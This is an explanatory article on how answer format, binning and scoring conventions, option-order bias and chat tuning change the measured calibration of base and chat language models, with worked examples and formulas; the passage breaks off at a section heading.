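# How answer format changes whether base and chat language models appear calibrated

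## What calibration measures, and what counts as an answer

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same test to language models because users who cannot check an answer want to know how far to trust it. The test requires a confidence level for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. For a language model, both depend on the answer's format.

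A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The network first produces a raw score z for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

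$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a lower temperature sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, so confidence in the top token falls even though the order stays the same.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Since it tends to continue whatever document it receives, testers often give it a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the question (a zero-shot prompt shows none). Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on example instructions and replies. Preference optimisation, with algorithms such as PPO or DPO, then raises the probability of replies that people prefer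 or a reward model scores highly. Some developers add further reinforcement learning that rewards, for instance, correct final answers to mathematics problems. A chat model normally receives its input through a chat template, a set of markers that divide the prompt into user and assistant turns.

### The standard measures

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p between 0 and 1, a share p of the predictions with that confidence is correct. For example, of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration describes a set of predictions as a whole and doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, without indicating which answers are wrong.

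A finite test rarely contains many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so testers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of them. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

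$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.5. If it gets 48 of the first group right and 22 of the second, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

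The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example it comes to 0.202. Lower is better for both measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time, whereas the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. A model can also rank its answers well and still be miscalibrated. If it gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but the probabilities for the wrong answers are far too high.

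ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model in the example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and both gaps add to its ECE. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04, half the ECE.

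### One question in four formats

Suppose a lettered multiple-choice test asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" The prompt contains the question, four options (A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne, D. Perth) and the word "Answer:". The tester reads off the probability of each letter as the next token, say 0.24 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.02 for D. The confidence in Canberra is the probability of one token, "B". The letter probabilities add up to only 0.90 because the reply could also begin with "The" or "Canberra". Dividing by that total raises B to 0.62. This isolates answer uncertainty, meaning how the model splits its probability among the options given that it replies in the expected format, and discards format uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to reply in that format at all.

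In this setting, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found large base models to be well calibrated, as reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also tested true/false questions, in which the prompt proposes an answer, such as "Canberra", and asks whether it is true or false. The probability that the model gives to "true" is called P(True). The tester still reads a single token, but the model now judges each option separately. It could give Canberra a P(True) of 0.8 and, in a separate prompt, give Sydney 0.6, because nothing in the procedure forces the two numbers to add up to 1 or less. Guessing gets half of these questions right if half the proposals are correct, as they were when Kadavath and colleagues paired each correct option with one randomly chosen wrong option. When the proposals are the model's own answers, the share of true ones depends on how good the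 model is.

When a model has to write a short phrase, it can give the same answer in many forms, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Each string has its own probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model might put 0.55 on the bare name, 0.35 on various sentences containing it and 0.10 on Sydney. The most likely string then has a probability of 0.55, although the right city has 0.90 in total. Kadavath and colleagues gave this as a reason for showing the options first, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would otherwise split the probability of one answer. One way to avoid this is to add the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports good calibration for base models measured this way.

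Length also lowers an answer's probability. A sentence of eight tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.43. Many testers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 here, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. This score also changes with the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a set of answers from chat models fixed and computed the score after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, though their accuracy was the same.

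When a model is asked for a paragraph about Canberra, there is no single answer to score. The paragraph may say that Canberra is the capital, that building began in 1913, that Walter Burley Griffin and Marion Mahony Griffin designed the city, and that Parliament moved there in 1927. A tester has to decide whether to measure confidence in each claim or in the whole paragraph, and the two can differ greatly. If five claims each have an independent 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.59. Asking for several facts together can also make each one harder to get right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared the same facts in separate short questions and in one longer request. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions, and in the long answers accuracy declined for facts that came later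 in the request.

### How the format moves the score

The formats differ in difficulty, then, and difficulty alone changes the calibration error. The plainest case is a model that has the same confidence q in every answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that with accuracy a its scores are

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

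At full confidence (q = 1) both equal 1 − a. If such a model gets 80% of lettered questions right, its ECE is 0.2. If it gets only 30% right when it has to produce the answers itself, its ECE is 0.7, even though its confidence has not changed. 1 − a is also the maximum ECE for any model that is never underconfident in any bin, because its ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, and average confidence cannot exceed 1. A model with 95% accuracy therefore cannot look very overconfident, however poorly it assigns confidence.

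Yang and colleagues compared different models and found that larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 averages for pairs of models). Their algebra also applies to one model in two formats. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) makes this second comparison with models from 2024. It tests each model twice on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, once without options and once with the right answer among three plausible wrong ones.

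| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.46% | 0.750 | 47.43% | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o | 35.14% | 0.450 | 73.42% | 0.037 |

Chhikara concludes that answer choices improve the alignment of confidence with accuracy. ECE did improve, but it is less clear that the confidence did. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, adding options changed average confidence from about 0.83 to 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini and from about 0.80 to at most 0.77 for GPT-4o. Confidence seems to have barely moved, while accuracy rose by 38 or 39 percentage points for both models. The estimate is crude, partly because the models left 7% to 8% of the open questions unanswered, but it suggests that most of the improvement in ECE came from the easier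 task.

Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied difficulty and kept the format fixed. They asked eleven chat and reasoning models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. With the narrowest margin, one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With wide margins, they tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes with difficulty, but not by enough, so a harder format will tend to produce more overconfidence even when the format itself doesn't distort the model's probabilities.

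The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. On a lettered test, a tester may count only the model's top choice or may treat the probability of every option as a prediction. Suppose a model is fully confident and has 60% accuracy on questions with four options. If only the top choice counts, the ECE is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. If all the options count, a quarter of the predictions have confidence 1, and 60% of those are correct, a gap of 0.40. The other three quarters have confidence 0, but they include the right answer on 40% of the questions, so 13.3% of them are correct. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.133 = 0.20, half the previous figure. Under this second rule, a fully confident model with accuracy a on K options has an ECE of 2(1 − a)/K. The same confidence and accuracy would therefore give 0.40 on true/false questions and 0.08 on questions with ten options.

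Published work uses both conventions, sometimes within one paper. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from all the options but compute ECE from the top choice only, which they note makes the ECE larger. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes an ECE over all four options, but reports 0.421 for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, at an accuracy of 58.1%. A fully confident model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.419 on its top choice and 0.209 over all options, so the reported figure looks more like a top-choice ECE.

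Papers also differ in how they bin predictions. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1. The choice matters most when confidences cluster on a few values, as they often do when a model states its confidence as a percentage. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE with both equal-width and equal-count bins on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, using the same answers and stated confidences. The results differed by up to 0.037, which is as large as the entire ECE that Chhikara found for GPT-4o with options.

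## Why base models look calibrated on lettered multiple choice

Base models have been best calibrated on lettered multiple choice. The tester reads the probability of each option letter and takes the highest as the model's confidence, sometimes after dividing it by the total for all the letters. This suits base models unusually well because next-token training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, and here the next token is the answer. The tester also doesn't have to multiply probabilities along a sentence, correct for its length, or decide which wordings mean the same thing.

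### The first broad test

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, along with MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, the logic test LogiQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each option had a label such as "(B)", and the model had to answer with the label alone.

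The largest models tended to be well calibrated on all five sets, including LogiQA, which was hard for them, and TruthfulQA, which was designed to be somewhat adversarial. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. It was typically good zero-shot and better with five solved examples in the prompt. The BIG-Bench examples came from the same subtask as the question, so they could provide information about the subject as well as the expected answer format.

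Kadavath and colleagues also found poorer calibration with BIG-Bench's default format than with lettered options. The default format prints the word "choice:" before each option instead of a letter, and the model has to write out the full text of the option it selects. They expected letters to help partly because each answer then corresponds to a single token. Their other reason was that the model should see the options before choosing, but the default format shows them too, so the comparison bears mainly on the first reason.

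Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the good calibration. An overconfident model whose confidence never changed would have a larger ECE on harder tasks, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-Bench tasks. This suggests the models' confidence fell on tasks where they did worse. The result holds for the collection as a whole, but the models were fairly badly calibrated on some individual tasks with many questions. Newer base models can also do well on lettered questions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports MMLU ECEs of 0.036 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.061 for Qwen3 8B.

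### Two uncertainties in one probability

A low letter probability can mean that the model has little confidence in the answer, or that it is unlikely to reply with a letter. Suppose the letters A to D on a four-option question receive probabilities of 0.12, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, which total 0.20. The raw confidence in A is 0.12, but dividing by the total gives 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

If the model answers 60% of questions like this one correctly, the raw probability of 0.12 makes it look underconfident by 0.48, while the renormalised probability of 0.60 matches its accuracy. The raw figure could not be a sensible confidence in the leading option, because when one of four options must be correct and their probabilities add up to 1, the highest is at least 0.25.

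He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, put this distinction into a formula. Let x be the prompt, y a reply and F the format of that reply, for instance "begins directly with a choice". They assume that every reply has exactly one format. The probability of a reply is in general a sum over formats, but under this assumption only one term of the sum is not zero:

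$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

The format term is the total probability of all replies in format F. In the example, the format term is 0.20 and the answer term for A is the renormalised probability, 0.60. Their product is the raw probability, 0.12.

To measure how much each term contributes, He and colleagues tested base models from the first two Llama generations, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The seven tasks were MMLU, LogiQA, TruthfulQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, and two classification tasks, one labelling online comments as toxic or non-toxic and the other labelling film reviews as negative or positive. They ran each task zero-shot and with five examples. They defined confidence as the raw probability of the top letter over the whole vocabulary, so any probability the model gave to tokens other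 than the answer letters reduced its measured confidence.

They also compared two ways of asking for the letter. In the "A" format, the model had to produce a bare letter after "Answer:". In the "(A)" format, the prompt ended with an opening bracket, and the tester read the letter probabilities after it. The bracket removes most of the uncertainty about format, because nearly all replies that open with a bracket are labelled choices. A bare "A" is more ambiguous, since it can also begin an ordinary English sentence.

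On MMLU in the "A" format, the base models were underconfident zero-shot and assigned little total probability to the answer letters. With five examples, that total rose and ECE fell clearly. The zero-shot and five-shot results were much closer in the "(A)" format, which suggests that the examples did not work mainly by improving the models' judgment of the answers. He et al. also measured the probability of the bracket, which rose with examples in much the same way as the total for the bare letters. This is consistent with both reflecting the format term.

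In the example, five solved questions might raise the letters' total from 0.20 to 0.98. If each letter's share of that total stays the same, the raw confidence in A becomes 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59, and the model looks calibrated without renormalising. He and colleagues assume that a base model's probabilities for the options are well calibrated once the format is settled. Llama 2 70B, the largest base model they tested, fitted this assumption most consistently across the seven tasks.

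The factorisation also helps reconcile the two studies. Kadavath and colleagues described zero-shot calibration as typically good, whereas He and colleagues found a very large gap between zero-shot and five-shot ECE, particularly in the bigger models. He and colleagues averaged over both answer formats and used raw probabilities, so their result includes the cases in which the format term worsens calibration most. The two studies also used different models, so format may explain only part of the disagreement.

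The choice between raw and renormalised probabilities still affects published results. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated ECE both ways for five small chat models on five datasets, with five versions of each prompt. Across the 125 combinations, the two values differed by an average of 0.149, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of cases. The largest difference came from Mistral 7B Instruct when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With a prompt that changed the output format, its ECE was 0.891 from raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend using renormalised probabilities for comparisons between papers, and ask testers to state which kind they used.

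Their results also suggest that examples in the prompt don't always establish the answer format. Prompts with three examples had some of the largest differences between the two ECEs. However, these results came from chat models, while He and colleagues drew their conclusion about examples from base models.

Renormalising also leaves out replies that don't begin with an answer letter. When the letters' total probability is 0.20, four out of five replies sampled from the model would be of this kind, and the renormalised 0.60 doesn't apply to them. If the total is tiny, say 0.002, small accidental differences between the letters can dominate the result. Reporting the letters' total probability next to the renormalised ECE shows readers how far the test departs from the model's normal output.

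### Option order and letter preference

Even after renormalisation, a letter's probability depends partly on the letter itself. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of three base models in their test.

| Base model | Original order | Right answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
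|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

Llama 30B's accuracy varied by 27 percentage points on the same questions and options. Different models favoured different letters, and the effect was much smaller in Llama 2 70B. In a separate sample of 1,000 questions, where each letter was the right answer 250 times, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

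These two results allow a rough estimate of the model's accuracy when it chooses a given letter. Llama 30B was right about 49% of the time when it answered A (0.25 × 0.682 / 0.346) and about 65% of the time when it answered D. The estimate combines different samples of questions, but the difference is large. A preference for A therefore raises the model's confidence in the answers that are less reliable. A reliability diagram that pools all the letters can hide this, because overconfidence on A and underconfidence on D partly cancel within a bin.

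Zheng and colleagues describe the bias with another factorisation. For a letter d and the option text o printed beside it,

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(d)\; P_{\text{debiased}}(o)$$

where the prior is the model's preference for the letter, whatever text stands next to it. In the question about Australia's capital, let the model's debiased probabilities be 0.50 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney, 0.12 for Melbourne and 0.08 for Perth, and let its letter prior be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D. With the options in their original order, Canberra is at B and receives 0.50. If the tester rotates the list, it receives 0.43 at C, 0.27 at D and 0.71 at A. With Canberra at D, the model even changes its answer to Sydney, at a confidence of 0.33.

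One remedy is to ask the question once per rotation of the options and average the probabilities of each option text. In the example this gives Canberra 0.48, close to the debiased 0.50, but it requires four passes through the model. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, needs less computation. It estimates the prior from rotations of a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and divides it out of the probabilities for the rest.

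The prior mixes a preference for a letter with a preference for a position in the list, since A normally comes first. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one experiment and removed them in another. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions of the right answer was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The letters therefore caused most of the bias in that chat model. Results varied more among the base models. Without letters, Llama 30B still had a pronounced position bias, and Llama 2 70B became slightly more biased on MMLU.

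Examples in the prompt can reduce the bias, but they can also change which letters the model favours. Llama 30B tended to avoid C zero-shot and to favour it with five examples. In He and colleagues' account of few-shot prompting, examples settle the format and barely affect how the model divides probability among the options. That account may be right about the main effect on ECE, but in some models the examples clearly do affect how probability is divided.

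#### When does the order change the answer?

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that order matters most when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. They used the correct answers to rearrange each question's options and find the highest and lowest accuracy each model could get. For GPT-4 on a set of logic puzzles, the range was 13.1 points around an accuracy of 92.3%. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, it was 70 points or more on two of the five tests. These ranges are extremes, because nobody arranges an ordinary test this way. Both models had also undergone chat or instruction tuning.

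Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, supplied broader evidence that includes base models. They took 41 versions of open models, some only pretrained and some tuned, and read the letter probabilities on 12 benchmarks with every rotation of the options. They distinguish two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option text changes under at least one rotation. The positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of how often the model picks each letter on those questions. Multiplied together, they give exactly the unevenness of the model's letter choices over the whole test:

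$$\text{pooled SD} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The overall bias score equals the flip rate times the skew because a question with a stable answer contributes equally to every letter, since the chosen option appears once in each position as the options rotate. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.07 therefore has the same score, 0.028, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.28. The second model changes its answer less often but favours certain letters much more strongly when it does.

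The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across combinations of model and benchmark. This relationship is partly arithmetic. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. But Ok and colleagues found that the relationship also held where this limit had no effect, and that the skew followed the estimated letter prior.

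Chat models tested in 2026 fit the same pattern. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was 59.1% accurate, changed its answer on 54.7% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 mini, which was 81.8% accurate, changed its answer on 20.3%. On easier school science questions, these rates were 30.0% and 6.1%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small local models, cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercially hosted models, where position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. At higher accuracies, few errors remain for the order to influence.

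Within a given model and benchmark, Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. If one question that flips and one that doesn't are drawn at random, the one that flips has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. Order sensitivity and good calibration are therefore largely compatible. A model that gives 0.40 to one option and 0.38 to another may change its answer when the options move, but its confidence was modest to begin with. Calibration suffers more when a strong letter prior overturns a large gap or creates one, and pooled ECE doesn't measure how often that happens.

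Stable answers can still be wrong. In tests by Ok and colleagues, multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order removed about a third of the flips, but some of that reduction came from questions where the model then chose the same wrong option every time. Dividing out the letter prior reduced the skew but removed almost no flips.

Uneven accuracy across letters does not always indicate bias. Hanna and Feng found 41 questions in their MMLU sample whose right answer refers to other options, such as "all of the above", and in 37 of them that answer was D. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini to score each option in a separate prompt, so that order could not affect the result, its accuracy on questions with the answer at D was 77.4%. It was 82.6% once they excluded the questions whose answer refers to other options. In a test with a single fixed order, a difference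 between questions can therefore look like a preference for a letter, which is why the newer studies rotate the options.

### Confidence relative to the list

The lettered format also indicates that the answer is probably among the options. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model only has to weigh several concrete options against each other. This does not test whether it could recognise the right answer if that answer were shown alone.

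Listing the options can greatly raise a model's confidence in an answer. A model asked for the capital of Bhutan without options might give Thimphu a probability of 0.20 and spread the rest over many other names. If a test offers Thimphu alongside three names to which the model gave 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the model rescales these four probabilities to sum to 1, its confidence in Thimphu rises to 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Both numbers could be calibrated, because the model might be right on 20% of such questions without options and on 67% when a list excludes most of the alternatives.

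If the test writer replaces Thimphu with a name to which the model assigns zero probability, the three remaining names have a combined probability of 0.10, which renormalising scales up to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The model appears 50% confident in a wrong answer only because the calculation forces the probabilities to sum to 1. Raw letter probabilities don't reliably avoid the problem, because a prompt full of solved examples also pushes the model to choose one of the letters. Adding "none of the above" lets the model reject the other options, but when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with it, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

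## How chat tuning changes the probabilities on option letters

Chat models usually answer lettered questions more accurately than the base models they come from, but their letter probabilities match their accuracy much less well than the base models' do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on MMLU with six pairs of open models. They ran each base model on a plain prompt, and its chat version both on the same prompt and with its chat template. With the template, the question was in the user's turn, and the assistant's turn already began with "Answer:". In all three cases, they measured the probability of each letter from A to D as the next token.

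| Model | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | ECE, chat version, plain prompt | ECE, chat version, template | Accuracy, chat version, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% |
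| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training, and it occurs even without the template. The increase from tuning ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average would be about 9 points.

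The template's smaller effect is harder to interpret because the two prompts also introduce the question in slightly different words. Sanz-Guerrero et al. link it to chat models tending to give higher confidence to answers in their own turn. In an earlier, similar comparison on older chat models, He et al. found about the same accuracy and ECE with and without the conversation format when the prompt included five solved examples.

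The ECE values in the table look like top-choice scores, although the paper describes a score over all four options. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.421 is almost exactly 1 minus its accuracy, which is what top-choice scoring would give a fully confident model. Its Brier score of 0.416 also suggests top-choice scoring, since a fully confident model with the same accuracy would score only about 0.21 over all four options. The table's figures therefore shouldn't be compared with all-option figures from other papers.

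On that reading, accuracy plus ECE roughly estimates the chat models' average confidence. With the template, the sum is about 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.97 for both Qwen3 models, 0.99 for Gemma 3 27B and 1.00 for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3 30B has a third of Gemma 3 4B's ECE, but nearly all of that difference comes from accuracy, since the two models are almost equally confident. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an average confidence of at most 0.56. Tuning and the template together raised it close to 1, while accuracy rose by less than 9 points.

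Solved examples in the prompt don't undo this. He et al. compared Llama and Llama 2 with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, and found that every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model, averaged over tasks. Five examples in the prompt helped the base models a lot but made little difference to the chat models' calibration. In their factorisation, the examples could still change the chat models' format uncertainty, but this was no longer the source of the miscalibration. In the larger models, the accuracy gap between base and chat versions shrank or even reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

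### Early results and a simple repair

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2022, in what they call a quick experiment. They tested chat models that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the same base models that had done so well on lettered questions. The chat models' letter probabilities looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the raw scores by a single temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

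A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and that these are calibrated. Suppose also that tuning has the effect of raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{2.5}}{\sum_j p_j^{2.5}}$$

Sharpening changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.002. The model still chooses the same option and is still right half the time on such questions, so its confidence is too high by 0.25. Applying a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so T = 2.5 exactly restores the original probabilities. Temperature never changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

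Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. They also noted that in earlier work on gender bias, the RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. This suggests that the training had mainly sharpened the probabilities there too.

Later papers often cite a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On one subset of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it (the chart labels the post-trained model "ppo"). Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the increase, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used.

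The tuned GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 may not be directly comparable with Gemma 3 4B's 0.421, because OpenAI's chart bins the probabilities of all four letters. Binning all four rather than only the top one halves the ECE of a model that always puts all its probability on one letter. With GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU as a whole, 86.4%, such a model would have an ECE of 0.068. If OpenAI computed the ECE from the same bins as the chart, and accuracy on the subset was similar, the tuned GPT-4 was about as badly calibrated as that model.

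### Why reward concentrates probability

Next-token training and reward favour different probabilities for the same uncertain question. Take a group of questions on which the evidence available to a model leaves a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that B is. If the model gives A a probability of q, its expected loss in next-token training is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is 1.85, because B is right on four questions in ten, and the loss on each of those is 4.6 when B has a probability of 0.01. The training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequencies.

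Now suppose the model samples a letter and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If q is the probability of sampling A, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. A model that samples in proportion to the evidence (q = 0.6) is right 52% of the time, and a model that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The expected reward rises with q, so it is highest at q = 1 rather than at q = 0.6.

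In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the one it started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With starting probabilities p, tuned probabilities q and rewards r, the training maximises

$$\sum_i q_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each q equal to a constant, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. This gives r − β ln(q/p) = constant for every option, and therefore

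$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j p_j\,\exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

Tuning multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β). In the example, the expected rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.2, the odds of A over B grow from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.2/0.2) = 4.1, so A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80. With β = 0.05, it rises to 0.99. A weaker penalty brings the result closer to always picking the more likely letter.

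Chat tuning mostly uses human preferences between two replies instead of a reward for correct letters, but the same formula applies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of preferences, a 70% chance that people prefer one reply corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model gives both replies equal probability, the optimally tuned model favors the preferred reply with odds of (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β. It would produce that reply 70% of the time with β = 1 and 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1, even though 30% of people prefer the other one.

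Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, it means that

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where π is the tuned model's probability and P the share of people who prefer y_w. DPO aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model, and its data can make the collapse worse. If a pair of replies appears only once, with one label, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the odds grow, and no finite value is large enough to reach the minimum.

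None of this yet explains the probabilities on option letters, since ordinary preference data consists largely of conversations. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse generalises, so that a model that has learned to strongly favour one of two replies also strongly favours one of four letters, whether or not that letter is right. If they are right, training on preferences alone, without new knowledge of the test subjects, should raise the model's confidence on those subjects.

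### Which part of the training does it

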